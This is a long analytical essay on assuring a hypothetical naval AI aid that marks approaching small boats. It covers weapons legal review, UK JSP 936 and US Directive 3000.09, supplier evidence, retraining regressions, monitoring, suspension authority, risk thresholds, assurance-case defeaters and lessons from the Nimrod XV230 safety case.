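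If software decides when to fire, it makes a judgement that the navy used to train a person to make. Spayne and colleagues propose a method for certifying such a weapon as "safe to operate itself safely". The method is useful because it requires someone to test the decision to fire as well as the gun's mechanics. But a qualified sailor can draw on general experience in a situation the examiners didn't foresee, while a model that passed the same tests may not cope. Under JSP 936, responsibility also stays with humans, including for a death, so a certificate covering both the mechanics and the decision to fire would still need to name the person who chose the place, the time and the firing threshold.

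### Legal review of weapons

The system may also need a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

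A camera that outlines boats doesn't injure anyone itself, so a navy could treat it as surveillance equipment and never send it for weapon review. JSP 936 doesn't settle whether such a system needs one. The Ministry of Defence requires legal advice from the start of every AI project, but part 1 of JSP 936 mentions legal reviews only as an example of what a team's analysis of human and machine tasks should support.

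The aid can still shape an attack. About 100 boats approach the ship each day and the aid marks about two, so the boats that the officer hails, warns or aims at will mostly be ones it marked. (The dispute over the Minab strike also concerns planning software, which does not fire weapons.) The argument for review is stronger if orders tie the use of force to the mark. If the crew may fire warning shots at any marked boat that ignores two hails, the mark is arguably part of a method of warfare, and the reviewing lawyer needs to know that more than 95 in 100 marked boats are harmless. The sponsors can ask the lawyer in writing whether the aid is a weapon, rather than debate it themselves, and keep the answer in the assurance case.

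US policy has a similar gap. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval, even if software finds and points out the possible targets. If the navy connected the aid to a gun that the officer fires, the combination would probably be semi-autonomous.

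A gun that fires automatically might also avoid senior approval. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target materiel and not people. An attacker's skiff is materiel with people aboard, so the exemption might not apply to a gun that fires on one.

### What a buyer needs from the supplier

Much of the evidence belongs to the company that built the model. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, interviewed 15 people in government and industry for the Alan Turing Institute. Interviewees called AI assurance in defence "nascent" and said that suppliers making safety claims about their own products were like companies marking their own homework. Outside assessors often had little access to training data, and some buyers did not know what evidence they could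 request. Some organisations may assume that anything the government buys has already been assured. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but a buyer can check for each one before signing a contract.

The ship's sponsors need several things from the supplier, and each has a practical use:

- **Data history.** The sponsors need to know where the images came from and who labelled them. An interviewee in an earlier Turing study called data provenance the "biggest issue" with third-party AI, partly because copyright worries keep suppliers from being open.
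- **Test access.** The navy should be able to test the exact version it will use and see the raw scores. From a plain "threat" or "non-threat", nobody can work out how a different threshold would perform.
- **Known faults.** The supplier should report weaknesses found after delivery, including those that other customers discover.
- **Update rights.** The navy should be able to refuse an update, return to the previous version and have another company retrain the model.

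That earlier study also offers a form for recording the evidence. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, propose a system card that the supplier and the customer ideally fill in together. The template has six headings, shown here with invented entries for the ship:

| Heading | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Summary information | Version 3; outlines small boats for a watch officer; no connection to a weapon |
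| Mission properties and legal compliance | One port, in daylight, at anchor; the legal adviser's name and written advice |
| Supply chain | Another company trained the original model on images of unknown origin |
| Performance and security | Misses and false alarms by boat type; the red team's report |
| Ethical considerations | What local fishermen said about being hailed |
| Iterative requirements | Tests to repeat after every retraining |

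The completed card, which Powell and Oswald treat as the assurance case, is closer to a well-organised file of evidence, because the sponsors still need an argument that connects its entries to the claim. The proposal also includes skilled reviewers, contract terms and guidance on what counts as adequate evidence, which would make it harder to get a weak entry past the customer. It is based on 28 interviews and a workshop, and Powell and Oswald recommended trials on real systems.

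A card is useful only to the extent that the customer has a right to the facts on it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, finds that the UK Ministry of Defence's standard contract conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, but not training data or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The directive JSP 936 only recommends that contracts consider access to these, so the study overstates it by referring to a "right of access". The sponsors will have to negotiate for access, and the ministry reports a pressing need for more consistent contract terms.

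A small company whose main asset is its model may refuse to hand it over. CSIS suggests escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps the data, weights and settings and releases them if the supplier fails or refuses access. It also proposes a minimum notice period before a supplier can withdraw or materially change a service. Escrow is a sensible compromise, but the stored weights are of little use to a navy with nobody able to retrain the model. The contract could therefore require a rehearsal in which another team rebuilds and runs the aid from the stored files.

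### A retrained model that misses a familiar boat

Suppose the supplier retrains the model on footage from a winter at the port, and the navy plays recordings of the same 1,000 staged approaches to both versions:

| Boat type | Approaches | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatables | 700 | 35 | 14 |
| Open fishing boats | 250 | 13 | 5 |
| Fishing boats with awnings | 50 | 2 | 20 |
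| All | 1,000 | 50 | 39 |

The detection rate rises from 95 to 96.1 per cent, so the supplier can truthfully describe the new version as better. But the new version misses 40 per cent of boats with awnings, up from 4 per cent. Local crews take their awnings down in winter, so the new footage contained none, and the model lost some of what it had learned about them, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If more than about 8 per cent of attackers come in boats with awnings, the old version misses fewer attackers overall. Awnings are cheap, so attackers could easily fit them.

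After an update, the Ministry of Defence requires tests of existing behaviour as well as new behaviour, and it identifies catastrophic forgetting as a problem to rule out. It doesn't specify how finely to break down the results, and a team that looked only at the bottom row would pass the new version.

Even a small test of each boat type would probably reveal a failure this large. Suppose the team investigates any type that the system misses at least twice in ten approaches. The team would catch the awning problem about 95 per cent of the time. About 6 per cent of the time, it would wrongly flag a type whose miss rate was still 4 per cent. A smaller decline is much harder to detect. If the miss rate rose from 4 to 10 per cent, the team would catch it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting that rise reliably would take around 280 approaches per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions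 are tested on the same recordings.

Retraining also affects evidence that has nothing to do with boat types:

| Evidence | Does it survive the retraining? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Miss and false alarm rates | No | Recorded approaches by boat type, then a smaller live trial |
| Alert threshold | No, because the same score may now mean a different probability | The comparison of scores with actual results |
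| Red-team report | Only as a list of methods to try | The most successful attacks, plus a search for new ones |
| Confidence monitor | No | The test of which value should trigger a warning |
| Data history | Yes for the old images | A record for the new ones |
| Trial of the officer with the aid | In part | Watches with the new version's typical misses |
| Inspection showing no connection to the gun | Yes, if nobody changed the wiring | A quick check |

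Repeating everything after every update would be slow, and the navy might then avoid updates it needs. CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data within the same operational domain, and would keep full requalification for material changes, such as a new type of model, a new domain or a change in the risk profile. The winter retraining used fresh data from the same port, so it would look routine until testing revealed the new weakness against boats with awnings, which arguably changes the risk profile and makes the update material. A faster route is reasonable if it always includes the comparison by boat type and any serious decline triggers full requalification.

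Besides accepting or rejecting the new version, the navy could run it alongside the old one and alert the officer if either marks a boat. Together they would miss at most 21 of the 1,000 approaches. If the new version raised as many false alarms as the old one, the officer could receive up to 400 false alarms a season instead of 200.

### Who may suspend the aid

When an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Ministry of Defence requires that it be removed from use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. JSP 936 does not specify who removes it, so each project has to name that person.

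The captain should be able to switch the aid off at once. Because the captain knows about only one ship, somebody ashore also needs authority to suspend a version on every ship that carries it. Neither should need permission from the supplier or the project team, since both have reasons to keep the aid running. Bringing the aid back into use means accepting risk, so the risk owner should make that decision.

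The suspension order should specify a replacement, such as the previous version and two lookouts, so that the ship still has some warning of an attack. The crew can fall back on the previous version only if the supplier has kept it ready to install and they have practised installing it.

CSIS wants contracts to state in advance what should prompt a decision about retraining, such as a decline in performance, incident reports or a change in the operational environment, which would prevent many arguments. It also wants the RAISO to make the routine decisions, but the UK Ministry of Defence describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". An engineer who can read the table of boat types is a better choice, and the RAISO can check that somebody competent holds the job.

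### Monitoring in service

JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate", which the sponsors have to turn into numbers. The aid normally raises about 14 false alarms a week. The sponsors could investigate any week with 24 or more false alarms, or with five or fewer. If traffic is steady and the alarms are independent, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 70 weeks. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach the upper limit in the first week about 80 per cent of the time. The lower limit matters because an unusually quiet week may mean that salt on the lens is blocking the camera's view.

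Harmless boats can help show whether the model is failing to detect boats, one cause of missed attackers that false alarms do not reveal. Suppose five boats with awnings pass each day, and the ship's computer compares the radar tracks with the boats that the camera model has found. If the new version fails to detect 40 per cent of them, about ten radar tracks will have no matching boat after five days. This check cannot reveal attackers that the model detects but wrongly classifies as harmless, because the log will still show a matching boat for each track.

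The definition of an incident should be broad enough to include a fishing boat that comes within 200 metres without appearing on the screen, even if nobody is harmed, because an attacker could do the same. The crew should save the video, the scores, the model version, the threshold and the officer's own account before anyone restarts the system. The UK Ministry of Defence favours having working-level responsible AI officers in units, who would report AI incidents much as safety staff report accidents. The contract must also settle whether the supplier may see classified footage, since the company may be unable to find the fault without it.

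### Moving the aid to another ship

Suppose the navy copies the aid to a second ship. The software is identical, but the camera sits lower, so waves hide more of each hull, and the crew has never seen the aid fail. The Ministry of Defence's rule on differences between test and operational systems also covers this move. Before anyone reuses a model, the risk owner must have enough information about its weaknesses and the conditions it was intended for to understand the risk.

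When AI passes to another organisation, the receiving RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. Two Royal Navy ships come under the same RAISO, so this rule alone would not require anyone on the second ship to accept the risk. The sponsors should have the second ship's captain sign for it after reading how the ships differ, including which tests the navy has repeated on the second ship and which results it has carried over from the first.

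The UK Ministry of Defence expects more transfers from research and procurement teams to operational organisations. After a transfer, the people who know why a limit exists may move to other work. A note with only the instruction "do not use below 5 kilometres' visibility" is easier to ignore than one that also gives the reason, "because the system recognises boats too late to give warning".

### The US push for faster adoption

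All these checks take time, and the US government has decided that delay is the greater danger. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI) in use within 30 days of public release, and has made this a primary criterion for buying them.

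The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, which are the department's own rules. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth went further, calling such barriers "operational risks" and promising to blow them up.

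The memo does not abolish testing. The board can't waive requirements set by law, and the 30-day target applies to general-purpose models, not a specialised boat recogniser. But many safeguards are department policy, including Directive 3000.09, which the board appears able to waive under the memo. The memo also orders officials to update existing AI guidance to match the new strategy. This does not show that anyone has waived the weapons directive, but readers should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

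There is a serious case for speed, because a model protects nobody until it is in use. CSIS reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence used to take an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, and that since April 2026 it has had a three-month route for software and AI. Whether a particular delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the present system is, as two versions of the ship example show.

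Suppose the current model misses 5 per cent of attackers and an update would miss 4 per cent. With three attackers a month, delaying the update for a month of testing would result in 0.03 more missed attackers on average. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the update has a hidden fault, which raises its miss rate to 30 per cent and goes unnoticed for a season of ten attackers. If the tests would have found the fault, skipping them would result in 0.25 more missed attackers on average, about eight times as many as the delay.

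In the other case, attackers have switched to a new kind of boat, and the current model misses 60 per cent of them. If the update would miss 5 per cent, delaying it by a month would mean an average of 1.65 more missed attackers. Even the faulty version would miss only 30 per cent. Unless the update raises many more false alarms, the navy should install it immediately and test it in use, with lookouts on deck.

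Hegseth's rule gives the same answer in both situations, so it is a poor guide to a particular update, though it may still be a useful correction in an organisation that delays by habit. The measures he ordered also favour haste. They track speed of deployment, cycle time, use of the systems and effect on the mission. They would not include a civilian whom the crew shot by mistake unless officials chose to count such deaths under effect on the mission.

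Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs the board, also has a stake in the outcome. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that he has emphasised that the department used too little AI in the past. Someone with that view may grant waivers more readily than someone who must answer for accidents. A simple safeguard would be to attach each waiver to the assurance case, with a list of the missing evidence and the signature of the risk owner who accepted its absence.

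### Who sets the threshold

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, had already warned about this way of weighing risk in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argued that AI developers and allied safety organisations were using talk of an arms race to replace established risk thresholds with weaker ones of their own.

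A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society's representatives should decide whether it is acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people normally accept.

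Engineers often express thresholds as Safety Integrity Levels, four bands for how often a safety function may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in 1 to 10 per cent of cases, and the next allows 0.1 to 1 per cent. Judged on failure rate alone, the ship's aid would meet only the lowest level, because it misses 5 per cent of attacks. Even 300 staged attacks without a miss would barely support a claim to the next level.

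Traditionally, someone sets a safety threshold first, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind, an AI company, for a framework that uses a safety case to help set the threshold. They warn that familiar terms can mislead duty holders, the people responsible for managing a risk in defence, into approving systems that only appear to meet established standards. The ship's sponsors can guard against this by checking who chose the 5 per cent limit and when. If the supplier chose it after seeing the test results, showing that the system meets it proves very little.

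The paper's account of who is weakening the thresholds only partly fits what happened next. In January 2026 a cabinet member, not a company, announced that the risk of delay outweighs the risk of imperfect AI. Elected governments are entitled to make that judgement, although a memo to commanders is very different from the public deliberation that Starr had in mind. Developers still gain influence from the 30-day rule, because their release dates now set the military's timetable. The paper concentrates on general-purpose models, so its criticism applies less to a boat recogniser that a team builds for one task and tests against limits the navy has set.

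Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk in defence, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This conflicts with the UK principle of comparing AI with the method it replaces. An aid that matches the lookouts on average can still have a new weakness, as with the wooden boats, but without the comparison, a navy can't tell whether replacing its lookouts would make the ship safer. The navy can require the aid to do at least as well as the lookouts and add fixed limits for each type of boat and for harm to civilians.

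The UK system refers decisions about the gravest risks to people who answer to Parliament, which is closer to Starr's ideal than letting a supplier decide. However, JSP 936 sets no numerical limit on deaths or mistaken attacks, so each project has to decide again what is acceptable, usually in private. Only some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing the share of attackers that the aid may miss could help an enemy. The navy could publish how many harmless boats it is prepared to fire on without that risk.

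## Assembling and challenging the whole case

Once the navy has decided how many missed attackers and mistaken warning shots it will accept, the sponsors can write the claim at the top of the ship's assurance case. With invented figures, it might read:

> Over an average season at this port, in the approved conditions, a watch officer using the aid challenges at least 90 per cent of attacking boats before they come within 1,000 metres, and orders warning shots at no more than two harmless boats.

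The word "safe" is missing on purpose. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) passes on advice from two safety engineers at the University of York that, because no system is absolutely safe, a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled". People could argue indefinitely about whether a system is "safe", but a reviewer can check a count of challenged boats against a limit.

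Suppose the navy wants the aid to direct the officer's attention and, in the approved conditions, to replace the lookouts, who would come on deck only when a monitor raises a warning. The top claim then depends on six others:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | One defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance:** the aid marks at least 95% of attackers and at most 2% of harmless boats | 582 marks in 600 staged attacks; a season of recorded traffic | Real attackers use the same mix of boats as the trial crews | Most trial crews used grey inflatables |
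| **Operating conditions:** those rates hold up to the limits of the ODD | Sea runs at each limit and in the worst simulated combinations | The crew can tell when a limit has been passed | Sailors often overestimate visibility |
| **Deception:** the officer challenges at least 70% of attackers who use the stated disguises | 100 disguised approaches, of which officers challenged 82 | At most one attacker in five uses these methods | An enemy who learns that they work will use them every time |
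| **Controls:** monitors warn in time, and the aid and lookouts then miss at most 12% | Tests with fog, glare and frozen video; a trial of lookouts in haze | Nothing blinds the monitor and the model together | Both depend on one lens |
| **Users:** the officer responds to real threats and holds fire on harmless boats | A trial with 60 officers | Officers behave at sea as they did in the trial | They knew that every session contained an attack |
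| **Responsibility through change:** a named person accepts the remaining risk, and nobody uses a changed version without new tests | A signed acceptance; a rehearsed return to the old version | The supplier reports every change | The contract doesn't count new video software as a change |

Some assumptions become limits on how a system can be used. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects factory workers by their body heat. It works only if the heat gets through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear. The navy can't restrict which boats attackers use, so the sponsors have to test the system on more kinds of boat or narrow the claim.

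All six claims could also be true while the top claim is false. The ODD allows up to three boats to approach together, but each staged attack in the officers' trial involved one boat. If two attackers arrive at once, the officer may challenge only one of them in time. The sponsors therefore need a separate argument that the six claims together establish the top claim. To make it, they would have to add attacks by two and three boats to the trial.

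### Following one doubt through the argument

In the officers' trial, each of the 60 officers stood four watches, with one staged attack in each. The aid marked the attacker in three watches and missed it in the other. The officers received 480 false alarms but never ordered a warning shot at a harmless boat.

```
marked attackers challenged in time      175 of 180  =  97%
unmarked attackers challenged in time     36 of  60  =  60%

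all attackers, if the aid marks 95%:
0.95 × 97%  +  0.05 × 60%  =  95%
```

Even at the lower ends of both confidence intervals, the total is about 91 per cent. If the false alarms count as independent results, the trial also supports an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent on the share of false alarms that lead to mistaken warning shots, or roughly one such shot a season. Both halves of the top claim therefore appear to have support.

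Then a reviewer talks to one of the officers and learns that they were told in the briefing that every watch would contain exactly one attack. At the port, ten attackers arrive over about 300 daylight watches, so only about one watch in 30 contains an attack. The officers in the trial therefore had much more reason to keep looking than officers at the port would.

The promise also helped officers work out when the aid was wrong. If the last hour of a watch came without an attack, an officer could infer that the aid had probably missed one or was about to. Once she had challenged the attacker, she knew that any later alert was false and could easily hold fire. About 27 per cent of the trial's alerts were real, compared with 4.5 per cent at the port. The students in the alarm experiment described earlier responded less often as true alarms became rarer.

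Engineers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log of officers ignoring real attackers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. The briefing is an undercutting defeater because it means this trial can't show that officers are attentive at sea, though it doesn't show that they are inattentive. The trial is still good evidence that an alert officer can read the display and challenge a boat in time.

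The damage then spreads to other claims:

- **Users.** Both response rates and the warning-shot figure lose their support. If officers in ordinary service noticed only 20 per cent of unmarked attackers, the total would drop below 90 per cent once their response to marked ones fell below about 94 per cent.
- **Deception.** Suppose the officers in this test had the same briefing. The aid marked 60 of the 100 disguised boats, and the officers challenged 58 of those and 24 of the other 40. If they had noticed only 20 per cent of the unmarked boats, the total would have been 66, which is below the claim of 70 per cent.
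- **Controls.** The tests of the monitors survive. The trial of lookouts in haze does not if the lookouts also knew that a boat was coming.
- **Responsibility.** The risk owner signed after reading figures that the sponsors have now withdrawn, so she has to decide again.

The claims about performance and operating conditions are unaffected, because the software marks a boat, or fails to, whatever the officer expects.

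To close the gap, the navy needs a trial in which officers don't know whether an attack will come. The organisers should draw lots before each watch, with a one in five chance of an attack. If they instead promised one attack in every five watches, an officer who had seen four quiet watches would know that the fifth would bring an attack. To collect 240 attacks again, they would need about 1,200 watches instead of 240, or 7,200 at the port's real rate of one in 30.

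A one-in-five chance of attack is still far higher than at sea. The organisers could set the chance at one in two, one in five or one in ten for different groups of officers, and see whether performance falls as attacks become rarer. If it does, the sponsors must assume that performance is even worse at one in 30.

Staging surprise attacks on a ship with loaded guns would also endanger the people playing the attackers. The crew has to unload the guns for every watch in the trial, because unloading them only on attack days would tell everyone aboard when to expect an attack.

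### What confidence figures mean

Sponsors are often asked how sure they are of the whole argument. Suppose that, before anyone heard about the briefing, they put 5 per cent doubt on each of the six claims. The chance that all six are true depends on how the doubts overlap:

```
independent doubts:                     0.95^6        =  74%
at most one claim is ever false:        1 − 6 × 0.05  =  70%
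all six are true or false together:                      95%
```

Six claims that each look fairly secure can together leave more than one chance in four that the argument fails somewhere. If the sponsors want to be 95 per cent sure of all six, however the doubts overlap, they must keep the doubt about each claim below 1 per cent.

The 5 per cent here is the sponsors' doubt about their own judgement, not a miss rate. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates the question of how safe a system is from the question of how confident people can be in the answer. It treats this confidence as a subjective probability, so people who are 95 per cent confident expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Checking whether the sponsors' judgement is that good would require a long record of similar claims whose truth later became known, and no navy has such a record for boat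 recognition aids.

The briefing also shows how much such a figure depends on the reasoning behind it. Suppose the sponsors now put 40 per cent doubt on each of the claims about users, deception and controls, and keep 5 per cent on the other three:

```
separate reasons for doubt:     0.6^3 × 0.95^3  =  19%
one shared reason for doubt:    0.6   × 0.95^3  =  51%
```

If the doubts overlapped as little as possible, the figure would be zero. Here the doubts mostly share one cause, so 51 per cent is the most sensible of the three figures. The sponsors could not tell this from the calculation alone and had to trace the briefing through the argument.

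The total also doesn't show how wrong a claim might be. The claim that officers challenge 90 per cent of attackers is false whether the true figure is 89 per cent or 40 per cent, but 40 per cent would be far worse for the ship. The total also leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of. The figures are still useful for comparing claims and deciding what to test in the next month, but a reviewer who accepts 74 per cent without reading the argument learns very little about the ship.

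### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of the RAF Nimrod XV230 shows the danger of writing a safety case without seriously doubting its conclusion. On 2 September 2006 the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the wider causes.

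The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* says it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The danger was in the design, and the safety case completed in 2005 was the best chance to find it. A passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* says the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

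Some of its errors were easy to check. It stated that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area, but the area had none. It also stated that the hot pipe was used only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight.

They also estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. The review found that coupling leaks were occurring at a rate of about 30 a year in 1988. For both figures to be right, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year, which would require more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously.

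Three organisations handled the work, according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many were unresolved. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third phase and rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

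The review blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe that have no reason to check whether a fire extinguisher exists. The ship's sponsors could come to believe the same about the aid after a season in which it has worked without trouble and no attacker has come.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the services write safety cases themselves and call them "risk cases". Ministers accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014). In his 2017 speech he described the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced", which is hard to reconcile with the review's own summary. According to that summary, the ministry's team gave the fatal hazard its wrong rating, so bringing the work in-house would not have been enough.

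His complaint that operators were left out is stronger. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Any of the crew could have corrected the statement about the hot pipe. On the ship, 60 officers knew about the briefing, and the sponsors found out only because a reviewer asked one of them.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

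Critics have long complained that people who write assurance cases collect evidence for a conclusion they already hold. Haddon-Cave calls such cases self-fulfilling and says that a large diagram can give false comfort. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped invent structured safety cases, call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance.

Their main remedy is to write defeaters into the argument, as in the monitor template described earlier. A finished case may leave a defeater unanswered only if it records the doubt as an accepted risk. Answered defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts the case's authors considered and how they answered them.

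They also want authors to ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. Suppose officers who are alert in ordinary service would produce the trial's good result 80 per cent of the time, and inattentive officers would produce it 70 per cent of the time because the briefing made them pay attention. A reviewer who first thought it 50 per cent likely that officers are alert in ordinary service should then think it 53 per cent likely, a very small change for a trial of 240 watches.

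Independent review is the second safeguard, but it is not sufficient, since the Nimrod case had an independent adviser. Long documents make superficial review more likely. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up checking its presentation rather than its substance. They also usually know less about the system than its developers. The ship's reviewer therefore needs time with the crew and permission to watch a trial, as well as the file.

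Yu and colleagues tested whether four language models could review assurance cases. They found the models useful as assistants, though the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to help. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But even a perfect reviewer would have missed the briefing unless someone had put its text in the file.

Assessors may also disagree. If one assigns 2 per cent doubt to each of the six claims and another assigns 10 per cent, and both treat the doubts as independent, their confidence in the whole case is 89 and 53 per cent respectively. Asking which claim they disagree about most, and what evidence would change either person's mind, is more useful than averaging the two figures, which would hide the disagreement.

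Two assessors who work separately can also help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and six faults appear on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's faults, so she probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both assessors tend to find the faults that are easy to find.

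The sponsors should also write down, before each trial, which results would lead them to reject the aid. If they set the minimum at 90 per cent, a result of 86 per cent is a failure. Without that rule, people who have spent three years on the project will find reasons to accept 86 per cent.

There is little evidence that any of this works. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, support safety cases but report critics' complaint that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. They add that organisations adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it helps. Bloomfield and Rushby developed their approach from long experience with critical systems, which is a good reason to try it but doesn't show how well it works. The drone wargame described earlier supports using a second team, but it was a single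 exercise.

A navy could collect better evidence cheaply by planting ten known faults, such as a reference to a safeguard that doesn't exist, in a copy of the ship's assurance case and giving the copy to several reviewers. Half the reviewers would work as usual, and the other half would have to write defeaters. If the reviewers who wrote defeaters found clearly more of the faults, the navy would have a reason to make defeaters compulsory.

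### Where York's BIG argument changes the example

The University of York's BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) is a proposed way to fit the parts of an AI safety case together. It has separate arguments about ethics, the whole system, a model trained for one purpose, and any general-purpose model. The ship's six claims cover the whole system and the boat recogniser fairly well, but leave gaps on ethics and general-purpose models.

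The ethics argument has to justify trade-offs to the people affected or their representatives. The ship's case accounts for the fishermen only by setting a limit of two mistaken warning shots a season. They didn't agree to that limit, and a foreign navy is unlikely to ask them. At a minimum, the sponsors should record who spoke for the fishermen and whether that person could have rejected the limit.

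If the supplier adapted the aid from another company's general-purpose model, a criticism of the safety cases for such models is relevant. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI developers wait until a model is finished, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because they can't find a problem. In safety engineering, the argument begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Their example is aircraft, which are safe because of many careful engineering decisions and not merely because test flights didn't end in a crash.

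The criticism would apply to the ship if the supplier delivered a finished aid with a good test report but no record of its design. But a neural network is harder to explain than a wing, so the ship's sponsors have to rely more on tests and the controls around the model. Habli co-wrote both papers, so their agreement that a system's whole life matters is not independent support.

### Approve, restrict or reject

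The sponsors can now bring the risk owner a proposal and a set of rules that they wrote before the trials:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports all six claims and the step to the top claim, and the risk owner has accepted each remaining defeater in writing |
| Restrict | Some evidence has failed, but the navy can enforce a limit that makes it unnecessary, and the rest supports a narrower claim |
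| Reject | No enforceable limit would be enough, or nobody could collect the missing evidence in a reasonable time |

Under these rules, the risk owner can't approve the plan to replace the lookouts, because the evidence about the officers has failed.

She could approve a restricted use in which the lookouts stay on deck, where they can't see the aid's screen, and the officer must check every boat they report, whether or not the aid has marked it. The narrower claim is that the ship misses no more attackers than it did with lookouts alone. This claim doesn't depend on how well officers notice unmarked boats, because the lookouts search the water as they did before. Its main defeater is that the officer may trust the absence of a mark on the screen more than a lookout's report, so the navy should watch for slow responses to those reports.

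The limit on mistaken warning shots also no longer has evidence to support it. Until the new trial is complete, the captain could require her own permission before anyone fires a warning shot at a boat that only the aid has reported. The restriction also needs an end date, or the navy may come to treat it as an approval.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detects it, and whether people could then recover. If the restricted aid is a nuisance, the captain can switch it off and rely on the lookouts already in place. If the navy connects the aid to an automatic gun, a mistake may kill a fisherman before anyone notices it.

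The gun also fails because its limit on mistaken attacks would take 30 seasons to test at this port. The earlier example allowed one attack on a harmless boat in ten seasons, or about one in every 100,000 harmless boats. By the rule of 3 / *n*, the navy would need to observe about 300,000 harmless approaches without a mistake to support that limit. Any retraining would restart the count. A fleet could collect the approaches faster, but they would come from other ports with other boats.

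This situation falls under paragraph 206 of JSP 936, the ban mentioned earlier on adopting AI with too much "assurance risk". This is risk in the assurance process itself, which can come from imprecise requirements, excessive complexity or unpredictable behaviour. The automatic gun might be accurate enough, but the navy would have to reject it because nobody could confirm that in time.
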